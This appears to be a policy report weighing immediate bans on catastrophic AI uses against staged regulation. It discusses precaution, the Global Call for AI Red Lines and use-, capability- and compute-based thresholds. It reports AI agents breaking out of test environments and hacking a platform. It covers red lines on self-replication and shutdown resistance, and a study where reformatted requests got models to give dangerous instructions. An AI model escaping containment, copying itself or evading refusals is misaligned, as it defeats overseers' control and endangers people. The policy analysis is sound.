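# Which uses of AI should be banned at once, and which regulated in stages?

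## What does it mean to ban some uses of AI at once and regulate the rest in stages?

Governments can forbid a risky technology, attach conditions to it, or leave it alone. Several proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would immediately ban uses whose failure could be catastrophic. Governments would regulate ordinary uses with rules that they tighten or loosen as they gain experience, and could still ban those uses later. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the largest law that roughly follows this pattern.

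Suppose a state gave an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. If the system mistook a sensor fault for an incoming attack, it would launch missiles within minutes. Nobody could call them back, and no court could give the victims a meaningful remedy. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) says prohibition may be appropriate for nuclear command, because AI could make an accidental launch more likely "without proportional benefits". In the United States, Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a bill on military AI, would leave the launch decision to the president alone.

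Suppose a program that ranks job applicants for a chain of shops marks down everyone with a gap in their employment record. Some qualified people lose jobs they should have had. That harm is real but limited. The employer can compare the rankings with how the people hired later performed, a rejected applicant can sue, and the vendor can correct or withdraw the program. But these remedies depend on someone checking for errors. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that AI errors "can scale silently and systemically", unlike many human mistakes. If a hundred employers buy the same program, it may reject the same applicants everywhere, and no single employer will see the pattern.

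### Degrees of harm

The hiring program is an everyday use of AI. Its failures are limited in scale, and people can notice and correct them and compensate the victims.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity could survive. Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives, for example, several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, but counts everyone affected, not only those killed. An attack with a virus engineered with AI's help that killed five million people would meet the first threshold but might not meet the second.

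An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. If AI systems came to run armies, industry and government, and nobody could ever again overrule them, the outcome would be existential even if everyone were still alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes and distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction. Some papers, including *Dimensional Characterization*, count existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. This report treats the two as separate categories, divided by whether humanity could recover.

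All of these are points on one scale, and a single system can pose risks at several of them. One mistaken nuclear launch might destroy a city. An exchange between two large arsenals might kill hundreds of millions, and it is uncertain whether the survivors could ever rebuild. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues against any sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and the rest. But the paper is about how to define a field of research, while a legislator has to draw a line, because a ban either applies to a system or does not. The natural place to draw it is at existential risk. Staged regulation depends on learning from failure, and after an existential failure, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts it, "learning from failure becomes impossible by definition".

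### From disclosure to prohibition

Regulators have a range of tools between leaving a use alone and forbidding it for good.

| Tool | What it demands | When the use may go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The provider tells users or an authority that AI is at work and what its limits are | At once |
| Testing | The provider checks the system against stated standards and records the results | When the provider has done the tests |
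| Licensing | An authority examines the evidence and grants or refuses permission | Only with permission |
| Moratorium | Everyone stops for the time being | After a set date, or when stated conditions hold |
| Permanent ban | Everyone stops | Never, unless lawmakers repeal the ban |

The largest step in the table is from testing to licensing, because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must give a reason to allow a use. Under disclosure and testing rules, an authority has to find a reason to stop it. The developer's reason can be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose in a given setting. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, takes the idea from the UK Ministry of Defence and points to aviation and nuclear energy as industries that already rely on this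 sort of preventive safety. At the light end of the table, Stanovsky and colleagues would ask only for warnings and disclaimers on tools that summarise text or generate images.

A moratorium can last for a set period or until a condition is met. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and review processes in place. The wording of such a condition matters, because if a legislature never funds the agency, the pause becomes a permanent ban without a vote to make it permanent.

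### What a ban can attach to

Slotkin's bill would ban the Department of Defense from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conduct domestic mass surveillance, or operate lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The same summary urges the department to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". These aims are compatible because the bill bans particular uses rather than AI models, so the department could still plan deliveries of spare parts with a model that it may not use to launch a nuclear weapon.

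A product ban takes a product off the market regardless of how buyers intend to use it. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned powdered medical gloves because the powder put people at risk of illness or injury, as Tech Policy Press notes in *The AI Red Line Challenge*. Europe's AI Act combines a ban on products with a ban on their use. Article 5 forbids anyone to place certain AI systems on the market, put them into service or use them, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

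A ban on development applies earlier, while a system is still being built. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all mental tasks (the bill's own definition is wider). Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of any such system. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives the main reason for stepping in this early. Once a company has built a system at great expense, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it. Aguirre faults the EU's Act on this ground, since it restricts deployment in Europe but leaves companies free to develop superintelligence.

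The choice also affects when a ban starts to protect anyone. An immediate ban applies before the use has caused harm and without a trial period under lighter rules, but it can be in force for years before anybody enforces it. *AI red lines*, by Russell and others, notes that governments typically enforce limits on human uses of AI after the fact, by penalising violations. Red lines are limits that must hold in all circumstances, and they apply to the behaviour of AI systems as well as to uses. A rule that no system may copy itself without authorisation is a red line on behaviour, and developers can design systems to follow it and test them before release.

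Existing prohibitions mostly target uses of AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, which covers the EU but not the United States or China, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) counted 90 prohibitions on a use, 24 on a capability and 13 on an outcome. They conclude that "enforcement waits on harm". That may be tolerable for a hiring program, but it defeats the purpose of a ban on AI in launch systems, unless inspectors can check beforehand that nobody has connected AI to one.

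### The scheme step by step

A two-tier scheme bans some uses at once and regulates the others. In outline it would run as follows.

1. An authority draws up a list of uses and asks of each how bad a credible failure could be, and whether anyone could put it right afterwards.
2. Lawmakers ban the uses that could fail catastrophically. These get no trial period.
3. Everyday uses go ahead under light duties such as disclosure, with testing or licensing where an error could cost someone a job, a home or their health.
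4. Providers and users report incidents, and auditors compare what the systems do with what their makers promised.
5. The authority tightens the rules on uses that do badly and loosens them on uses that do well. It can also move a use into the banned group, or out of it.

Parts of this approach already exist in the EU's AI Act. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes the Act as having a banned level at the top, a "high-risk" level with strict requirements below it, and then two levels with few duties or none. The European Commission must consider once a year whether the list of bans needs amending, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. Stanovsky and colleagues propose two tiers, with human oversight and audits for high-risk applications and warnings for the rest, but their proposal differs from this approach because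 it permits the applications in both tiers.

Step 2 is also narrower than many people who favour bans would like. In *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale*, the AI Now Institute calls for outright bans on emotion detection, the use of AI to deny health insurance claims and the replacement of public school teachers with AI. None of these uses threatens millions of lives. The institute's reason for banning them is that the public should decide whether and where AI is used at all, and the EU's list is also based more on fundamental rights than on the scale of disaster. A scheme that sorts uses by catastrophe alone would regulate all of these rather than ban them, at least at first.

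### Two meanings of "regulate, then prohibit"

The phrase can describe two different policies for everyday AI. Under one, all everyday uses are eventually banned, and regulation serves to phase them out in an orderly way. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, is a treaty of this kind. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a statement that more than 200 public figures signed in 2025, cites the protocol as one of its precedents, though not as a model for everyday AI.

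In *Hinton & Me* (2023), an essay on the site Against Professional Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Hanna comes close to proposing a fixed end for chatbots, but wants the ban now, with no regulated period before it. Hanna argues that people's excessive use of chatbots and other digital technology, amounting to addiction, undermines their capacity to think, care and act for themselves. The argument doesn't depend on runaway superintelligence, since Hanna holds that machines can never be rational in the way that people are. If Hanna is right, better accuracy would not help, because people come to depend more on a chatbot that works well. Hanna also rejected the six-month pause, because a pause implies that work will later resume. Hanna's position exposes a weakness in the fixed-end policy, because anyone who believes that ordinary use does serious harm needs a separate reason to allow it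 for some years more, such as the time people need to find substitutes.

The other policy prohibits only the uses that fail stated tests. A regulator might require a vendor to show by a deadline that its hiring program's rankings predict how well people do the job, and ban the use if the vendor fails to do so. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI systems that cannot do what their makers claim, draws on work that favours refusing such systems over reforming them. It cites a critique of "predictive optimization", the practice of using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about them based on the prediction. The critique calls this practice "presumptively illegitimate". A program that ranks applicants by predicted performance fits the description. However, a developer can rebut a presumption, and the paper does not call for complete prohibition of every system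 it criticises.

Under the conditional policy, what happens to a use depends on the evidence, so vendors have a reason to improve their products. If the outcome is fixed in advance, the evidence can change only the pace. Regulating in stages to learn about a use therefore fits the conditional policy, and most of the practical difficulty is in writing the tests.

### What to prevent and what to manage

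Aguirre instead distinguishes between kinds of AI development. In this view, governments must prevent some developments, above all a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre would add systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or are designed to escape containment. Governments must manage other developments, including the powerful general-purpose systems that already exist, with all their grey areas. This takes strong institutions and a graded system of licences. The lowest tier would only require a developer to notify the authority, while the highest would require quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before work starts.

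Aguirre writes in the chapter *How to not build AGI* that when something is prohibited, "definitions should be as crisp as possible", and verification and enforcement should be practical. A developer can escape a local ban by moving to another country, so states have to agree on one, and each will want to check that its rivals are complying. They can only do that if they interpret the ban the same way. Aguirre proposes a cap on the computation that goes into any AI output, starting at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which an inspector could verify. Aguirre concedes that this number is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

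Preventing these developments would not replace a list of banned uses, because a program with authority to launch missiles could be small and simple, far below any cap on computing. But a superintelligence might be dangerous before anyone used it, so a scheme that took both dangers seriously would need to ban certain developments as well as certain uses.

A precisely defined red line can also fail to track the risk it is meant to prevent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about red lines for AI that carries out AI research. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk, one of them said. A rule tied to a benchmark score is easy to apply, but a model can stay under the score and still be dangerous. Another researcher, who used to work at a leading laboratory,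 called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". *AI red lines* says every prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, but acknowledges that one of its own examples, "advising on weapons of mass destruction", is hard to define and hard to separate from what the user already knows.

The case for a two-tier scheme depends on whether regulators can distinguish the two groups of uses with rules precise enough to enforce and close enough to the danger to be worth enforcing. It also depends on whether the scheme would hold up against developers and states with strong reasons to break the bans, and against harms that build up among the uses it permits.

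## When is it right to ban a use before it has done any harm?

Regulators usually ban a product after it has hurt someone. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts, a garden game, in 1988 after a few deaths, according to Tech Policy Press. Because regulators wait for evidence, they rarely ban things that turn out to be harmless. They also learn how a product fails, which often allows a repair instead of a ban, but some people are hurt in the meantime.

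Waiting for harm before acting fails against existential risks. Taleb, Read and colleagues point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that people tend to prepare for a disaster only after they have lived through one. When nobody can recover from the harm, "such behavior guarantees extinction". A long record without disaster is also weak evidence of safety. Before the financial crash of 2008, economic data had looked so stable since the 1980s that people spoke of a "great moderation". Meanwhile, financial firms were growing more dependent on one another, and everyone who relied on the data was misled.

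Near misses can help because a small failure sometimes warns of a large one. The UN's scientific panel on AI described how, in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform (reported in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Regulators learned something about containment from the episode, and the harm was bearable. But some uses leave no room for a near miss. An officer who has to approve every nuclear launch can stop one prompted by a false alarm, but if an AI system can launch by itself, the same false alarm could start a war.

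### Grounds for an immediate ban

A legislator deciding whether to skip the trial period could ask six questions about a use.

- How many people could a credible failure kill or injure? Statutes that define catastrophe set very different numbers.
- Could anyone repair the damage or compensate the victims?
- How quickly would the harm unfold, and would people have time to step in?
- Would it reach people who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the use?
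- How strong is the evidence that the failure could happen?
- What would people lose by doing without the use, and could they get most of the benefit in another way?

The scale of a possible harm and whether it can be undone matter most. Trial and error is unacceptable when a harm would be both vast and permanent, but it can be acceptable when the harm would be only one of these. A faulty trading program might wipe out billions of dollars in minutes, but an exchange can cancel trades and a government can support banks. A surgical robot might kill a patient, which nobody can undo, but hospitals and courts have long experience of managing fatal errors one at a time.

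The case for a ban is stronger when a failure would happen too fast for anyone to correct it partway through. It is also stronger when the people at risk have not consented, although lack of consent is rarely enough by itself to justify a ban. Driving is legal, for example, even though drivers put pedestrians at risk without their consent.

Before a catastrophe has happened, the evidence for a ban has to be a plausible account of how the failure would occur, supported by tests, small failures or experience with similar systems. Some scientists would go further and put the burden of proof on developers, as licensing does. Under the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), developers could meet that burden with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that a system will not cross a red line.

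The last question affects how much evidence a legislator needs. Modest evidence of danger is enough if a ban would sacrifice almost nothing, but the evidence has to be much stronger if the ban would deprive patients of a cure.

### Three arguments for precaution

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious threat before science has confirmed it. Under the cautious version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. That wording permits early action but doesn't specify how far a government should go. Three arguments address that question, and they differ in how much they would forbid.

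The mildest answer comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that precautions against worst cases make sense when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, meaning its size multiplied by its probability. Second, politicians may delay without justification when precautions cost money now and the benefits arrive in the distant future. Third, people may not know the probabilities, which makes the problem one of uncertainty rather than risk. The first two reasons correct bad judgement, so a perfectly rational government would not need them. Only the third suggests that ordinary cost-benefit analysis might itself be inadequate.

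The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, says when people should prepare for the worst case. Gardiner borrows a rule called maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under maximin, one looks at the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probabilities altogether. As a general rule this would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. Gardiner therefore confines it to situations that meet three conditions:

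1. The people deciding lack reliable information about probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
3. Some of the possible outcomes are unacceptable.

Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly meets all three conditions. On the second, he cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost 2 per cent of world production. He also quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of that size would delay a doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. That delay is a small loss compared with a possible catastrophe.

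The second condition also explains why banning a particular use of AI is easier to justify than banning AI as a whole. A country loses some speed by keeping launch decisions in human hands, but giving up AI entirely would mean losing medical advances and economic growth that its people care about a great deal. Gardiner's argument would therefore not support a total ban without a further reason to think those gains small.

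Taleb and colleagues take the strictest position. They distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler can recover from losing half a fortune but not from losing all of it, because there is nothing left to bet. If each bet carries a probability p of ruin, the chance of being ruined at some point in n bets is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. People keep betting because each bet looks reasonable on its own, but if p is one in ten thousand, the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent after 10,000 bets and over 99 per cent after 50,000.

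Their other argument is about the size of the loss, which they measure by how much is destroyed and for how long. Extinction is permanent, so they treat it as an infinite loss. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. They therefore conclude that cost-benefit analysis is no use here and that the only sound policy is to avoid the risk entirely.

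The argument from repetition is the stronger of the two, though it assumes that the risk doesn't shrink. If the risk starts at one in ten thousand and halves with every repetition, the total risk never exceeds one in five thousand, however many times the use is repeated. A developer who could show that the risk was falling like this would have a partial answer to Taleb and colleagues, but would have to show it without having the accident that would prove the claim wrong.

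Taleb and colleagues would apply their principle only to harm that can spread through a whole system. They would severely limit genetically modified organisms, which they regard as a global risk, but not nuclear power, whose accidents they consider comparatively local and well understood. Farmers had been growing modified crops commercially for almost two decades when the paper appeared, but Taleb and colleagues do not accept a clean record as evidence against a risk of ruin. Their conclusion depends almost entirely on how they classify the risk, and no amount of safe use could change it. Legislators who applied the principle to AI would need to be very careful about which uses they classified as systemic.

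### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein defends precaution against catastrophe but is also a leading critic of the broader precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that its strong form leads "in no directions at all", because every option carries risks and the principle therefore forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. For example, a government that refuses to let AI help run an electricity grid avoids one kind of failure but may suffer more blackouts. Officials can't prove that either choice is safe, so a rule that requires such proof would rule out both.

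Defenders of the precautionary principle respond by narrowing it. Gardiner argues that the principle escapes the standard objections if it applies only when the three conditions are met, and even Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* accepts spending money to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster". With the grid, the possible harms on both sides are ones that societies survive, so officials can weigh them in the ordinary way.

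That reply doesn't cover every case, because the precaution may itself carry a catastrophic risk. A general might argue that a country whose leaders take too long to order retaliation invites a nuclear attack, and that automatic launch would deter one. Nuclear war is then the worst outcome whether automatic launch is banned or allowed, so maximin favours neither option. Someone has to judge which route to war is more plausible, and whether a safer measure would also deter an attack. For example, a state with submarines that can survive a first strike doesn't need to decide within minutes. Precaution still favours the ban here, but that conclusion depends on these judgments about the facts.

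The other objection is that tiny probabilities of vast harm could justify banning anything. A spelling checker might alter a word in a diplomatic message and start a war. If the loss is infinite and any probability above zero justifies a ban, the spelling checker must be banned too.

According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility "rather than a far-fetched fantasy". This excludes the spelling checker, because nobody can describe a credible way for a changed word to lead to extinction without diplomats intervening first. The threat of an automatic system launching weapons in response to a false alarm is realistic, because engineers understand each step.

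The line between realistic and far-fetched possibilities is not sharp, though. AI systems that copy themselves beyond anyone's control seemed more far-fetched before the breakouts of 2026. The philosophical article *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's approach more fundamentally, arguing that no single decision rule or formula captures what precaution is. If that is right, a legislature should answer the six questions by judgement rather than try to turn them into a score.

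### A ten-billion-dollar use

A calculation shows why expected value alone is a poor guide here. Imagine a use of AI worth 10 billion dollars a year that might, in any given year, kill all 8 billion people alive. Let each life be worth 10 million dollars, a figure of the order that US agencies use when they assess safety rules. The loss would then be 80 quadrillion dollars:

8 billion lives × $10 million = $80,000,000,000,000,000

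The use breaks even at the probability that makes the expected loss equal to the benefit:

$10 billion ÷ $80 quadrillion = 0.000000125, or 1 in 8 million a year

The use brings in 1.25 dollars a year for every person on Earth. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, a 1 in 8 million risk of death costs each person the same amount. In practice, the company and its customers would get the money, but everyone would bear the risk.

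| Estimated chance of extinction per year | Expected loss per year | Verdict by expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 800,000 | $100 billion | Ban |
| 1 in 8 million | $10 billion | Break-even |
| 1 in 80 million | $1 billion | Allow |

Nobody can find out which row is right. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 8 million a year, an observer would need about 24 million years without an accident. Surveys can't settle the question either. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite one from 2022 in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is a reason for concern, but it can't show whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred million.

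Engineers sometimes estimate the chance of a rare failure by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. Suppose a serious false alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, the AI system classifies it as real 1 time in 100, and the last safeguard then fails 1 time in 80. The estimated risk is 1 in 8 million a year. But this estimate is correct only if the safeguard fails independently of the system. If the same software fault causes both to fail, the safeguard gives no protection and the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, 80 times the estimate.

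A rule that relied only on expected value would therefore let whoever supplied the estimate decide. A developer could defend 1 in 80 million and a critic 1 in 800,000, and no test would settle the dispute. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for leaning towards the worst case. The first, ambiguity aversion, is that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable, so a legislator would act on the critic's figure. The second, risk avoidance, gives worse outcomes extra weight whether or not the probabilities are sharp, so it could support a ban even if everyone agreed that the chance was slightly better than break-even.

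Taleb and colleagues describe a further problem with approving uses one at a time. If a government allowed a thousand uses, each at break-even, the combined risk of extinction over a century would be about 1 in 80. Few people would accept that risk, even though each use would have passed the test.

The hiring program's errors, by contrast, can be measured and corrected. Suppose it rejects 10,000 applicants a year and an auditor rechecks a random thousand of them. If 30 deserved an interview, the error rate is about 3 per cent, give or take one percentage point, which means between 200 and 400 people a year. The auditor can estimate what those people lost, compare the program with human recruiters, and repeat the check the following year. A mistake in the estimate costs money and causes hardship until somebody corrects it. Gardiner's conditions aren't met, because the probabilities can be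 measured, and even Taleb and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis appropriate where harm stays local.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to turn such reasoning into an international agreement is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They presented it in September 2025, on the opening day of the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The signatories include ten Nobel laureates, former Irish president Mary Robinson and former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

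The organisers offered eight examples but did not endorse any specific red line, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Four examples concern uses of AI:

- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches or critical command decisions
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that deceive people into thinking that they are dealing with a human

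The other four concern what AI systems can do:

- uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack
- deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them

The Call never uses the word "extinction". The organisers explained that the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing, and that losing "meaningful human control" was a more concrete idea for policymakers. The choice won a broad coalition but left no single test for what belongs on the list.

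The organisers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and refine them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, they wanted a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers that would open the way to treaty negotiations. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) records that the Delhi summit led to a New Delhi Declaration and that the UN has set up its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign also continued outside the UN, with a London meeting of more than 140 leaders and experts that built on the Call (The Future Society, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 2026).

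Political support grew during 2026. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines and warned of existential risk (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). That month 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most capable AI systems, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

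But the United States opposes anything broader. President Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the Call's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). By early December, governments had announced no agreement of the kind the Call demanded.

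### Which red lines are about survival?

The six questions have different answers for different items on the Call's list. Consent doesn't help separate the five below, because all can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

| Red line | Worst credible failure | Speed, and chance of undoing the harm | Evidence | What a ban gives up | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Nuclear war, possibly existential | Minutes; no chance | Well-understood path from false alarm to launch | Some speed in a crisis | Existential |
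| Weapons without human control | Mass killing or a wider war | Seconds to days; deaths are final, but humanity could recover | Armies already use AI to select targets | Military advantage, perhaps soldiers' lives | Rights; catastrophic if armies use them in large numbers |
| Mass surveillance | Lasting repression | Years; difficult to undo | Existing practice | Some help in solving crimes | Rights |
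| Undisclosed impersonation | Widespread fraud and manipulation | Days to years; courts can order repayment | Existing practice | Very little, since disclosure makes the use lawful | Rights |
| Unauthorised self-replication | Loss of control over AI, possibly existential | Unknown; perhaps no chance once copies spread | Agents have escaped from tests, a related failure | Some research; authorised copying could continue | Existential |

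On nearly every question, AI in nuclear command is the strongest candidate for an immediate ban, and little would be lost by banning it. Guterres called putting AI into nuclear command a "recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Self-replication could be just as serious, but there is less evidence about how it would go wrong. The case for banning it immediately is still good, because people might be unable to stop the copies, and the ban would allow any copying that developers had authorised.

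Unlike a launch system, which does its damage when it fails, a mass surveillance system may do the most damage when it works as intended. The case against it doesn't require estimating a probability, because the harm occurs each time a government uses the system. That harm would become existential only if the system helped a regime to entrench itself permanently. In 2019 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, called for a ban on AI systems that could not comply with human rights law. Tech Policy Press credits that call with influencing UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which rejects mass surveillance and social scoring.

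Of the candidates for an immediate ban, undisclosed impersonation by AI is the least likely to cause a catastrophe. It is also one of the easiest to ban, because an honest business loses almost nothing by telling customers that they are talking to a machine. Legislators who want to ban impersonation or mass surveillance at once should argue that the ban protects people's rights. If they argue that human survival is at stake, opponents can attack the ban by disputing a risk that was never the real reason for it.

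### Do states already have a duty to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk without waiting for scientific certainty. They base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law that has grown beyond environmental protection to cover existential threats. They also base it on human rights law, which requires states to take active steps to protect life. They find that existing rules do not fulfil the duty. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the technology's risks, directly addresses extinction, though the Act requires a way to switch certain systems off.

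Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, as the paper acknowledges, and this is the weakest point in its case. The Rio Declaration asks states for cost-effective measures "according to their capabilities", which is much weaker than a command to prohibit. Even if courts accepted the duty, it would only require states to reduce the risk, which a government could claim to do by licensing or testing. The argument is therefore stronger against a state that does nothing than against one that regulates without banning.

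The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, takes the opposite approach. Its *Rules for Robots* would have regulators show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives and rank them. If an official says that AI misinformation swayed an election, CEI would first ask for hard evidence. The paper lists harms that are already visible, including breaches of privacy, biased decisions and wrong diagnoses, and warns regulators against acting before they have identified the problem.

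This is good advice for everyday uses, and people denied a job or a loan by a faulty program have a strong claim to regulators' attention. But if regulators followed it for a use that could cause extinction, they would need to accept evidence other than the harm itself, because after the harm nobody could act. CEI partly concedes this, saying that existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions" and that governments should give them priority once someone has shown the danger to be large enough. The remaining disagreement is about what evidence would be enough to show that.

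*Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a 2023 essay by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, combines the two positions. Frank would start with existential risk, because even a small one deserves attention. NASA was spending $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids for the same reason. Frank expected this order to prevent over-regulation too, because lawmakers would deal with the most serious dangers first and leave agencies to handle everyday uses sector by sector under laws they already enforce. He also counted on bipartisan support, which looks less secure now that the US president promises to encourage AI, "not rein it in".

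## Should the line follow the use, the capability or the computing power?

Frank's division of labour works only if lawmakers can tell which systems belong with the catastrophic dangers. A program that only ranks job applicants is easy to place, but a general-purpose model is harder because it can do many tasks and companies can build it into many products. A charity may use such a model to draft letters to donors while somebody else asks the same model for help attacking a hospital's network. If lawmakers ban only the attack, the attacker can still buy the model, but banning the model would also prevent the charity from using it for its letters.

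Legislators could regulate what people do with a system, whatever model it runs on. They could instead set a capability threshold, which applies once a model is shown to be able to do something dangerous, or a compute threshold, which applies once a developer uses more than a given number of arithmetic operations to train a model.

| Line drawn by | What it measures | Who can check it | When it can first apply | How it fails |
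|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | What people do with a system | Sector regulators, auditors and courts | When someone puts the system to work | Secret misuse, and uses that nobody listed |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | The developer, or specialists with access to the model | During or after training | Tests miss an ability, or somebody adds one later |
| Computing power | Operations spent on training | Anyone with the developer's records or a view into its data centres | Before training | Better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations |

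### Rules on uses

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators should normally target uses and their consequences. Programs for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person and raise similar worries about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can do these jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, legal documents and software. The stories might be unsuitable for children, the legal documents might contain invented facts, and the software might have security holes. These applications share only the model's technical properties, such as its size, and rules based on those properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

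Stanovsky and colleagues also favour regulating uses, because they distrust tests of models. When a car survives a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can infer that it would survive a slower one, because they know which physical quantities determine the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a good score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, does not guarantee how a model will behave in new conditions.

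To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark and wrote 20 versions of each, changing the format but not the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models and collected 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by up to 20 per cent. Sometimes a model refused a request in lower case but gave instructions when the same request was in upper case.

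Their two tiers therefore depend only on the application domain. The upper tier would include medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and legal decisions, and its auditors would examine what a system did in use rather than its test scores. Officials could sort applications this way without understanding how each new model works internally.

The experiment used fairly small models that are now far behind the best. It also measured whether a model would refuse a request, not whether it could help. A model that refuses one version of a request and answers another has the ability to help. The result makes it harder to certify that a model is safe, but a regulator can still show that a model is dangerous by finding one version that it answers.

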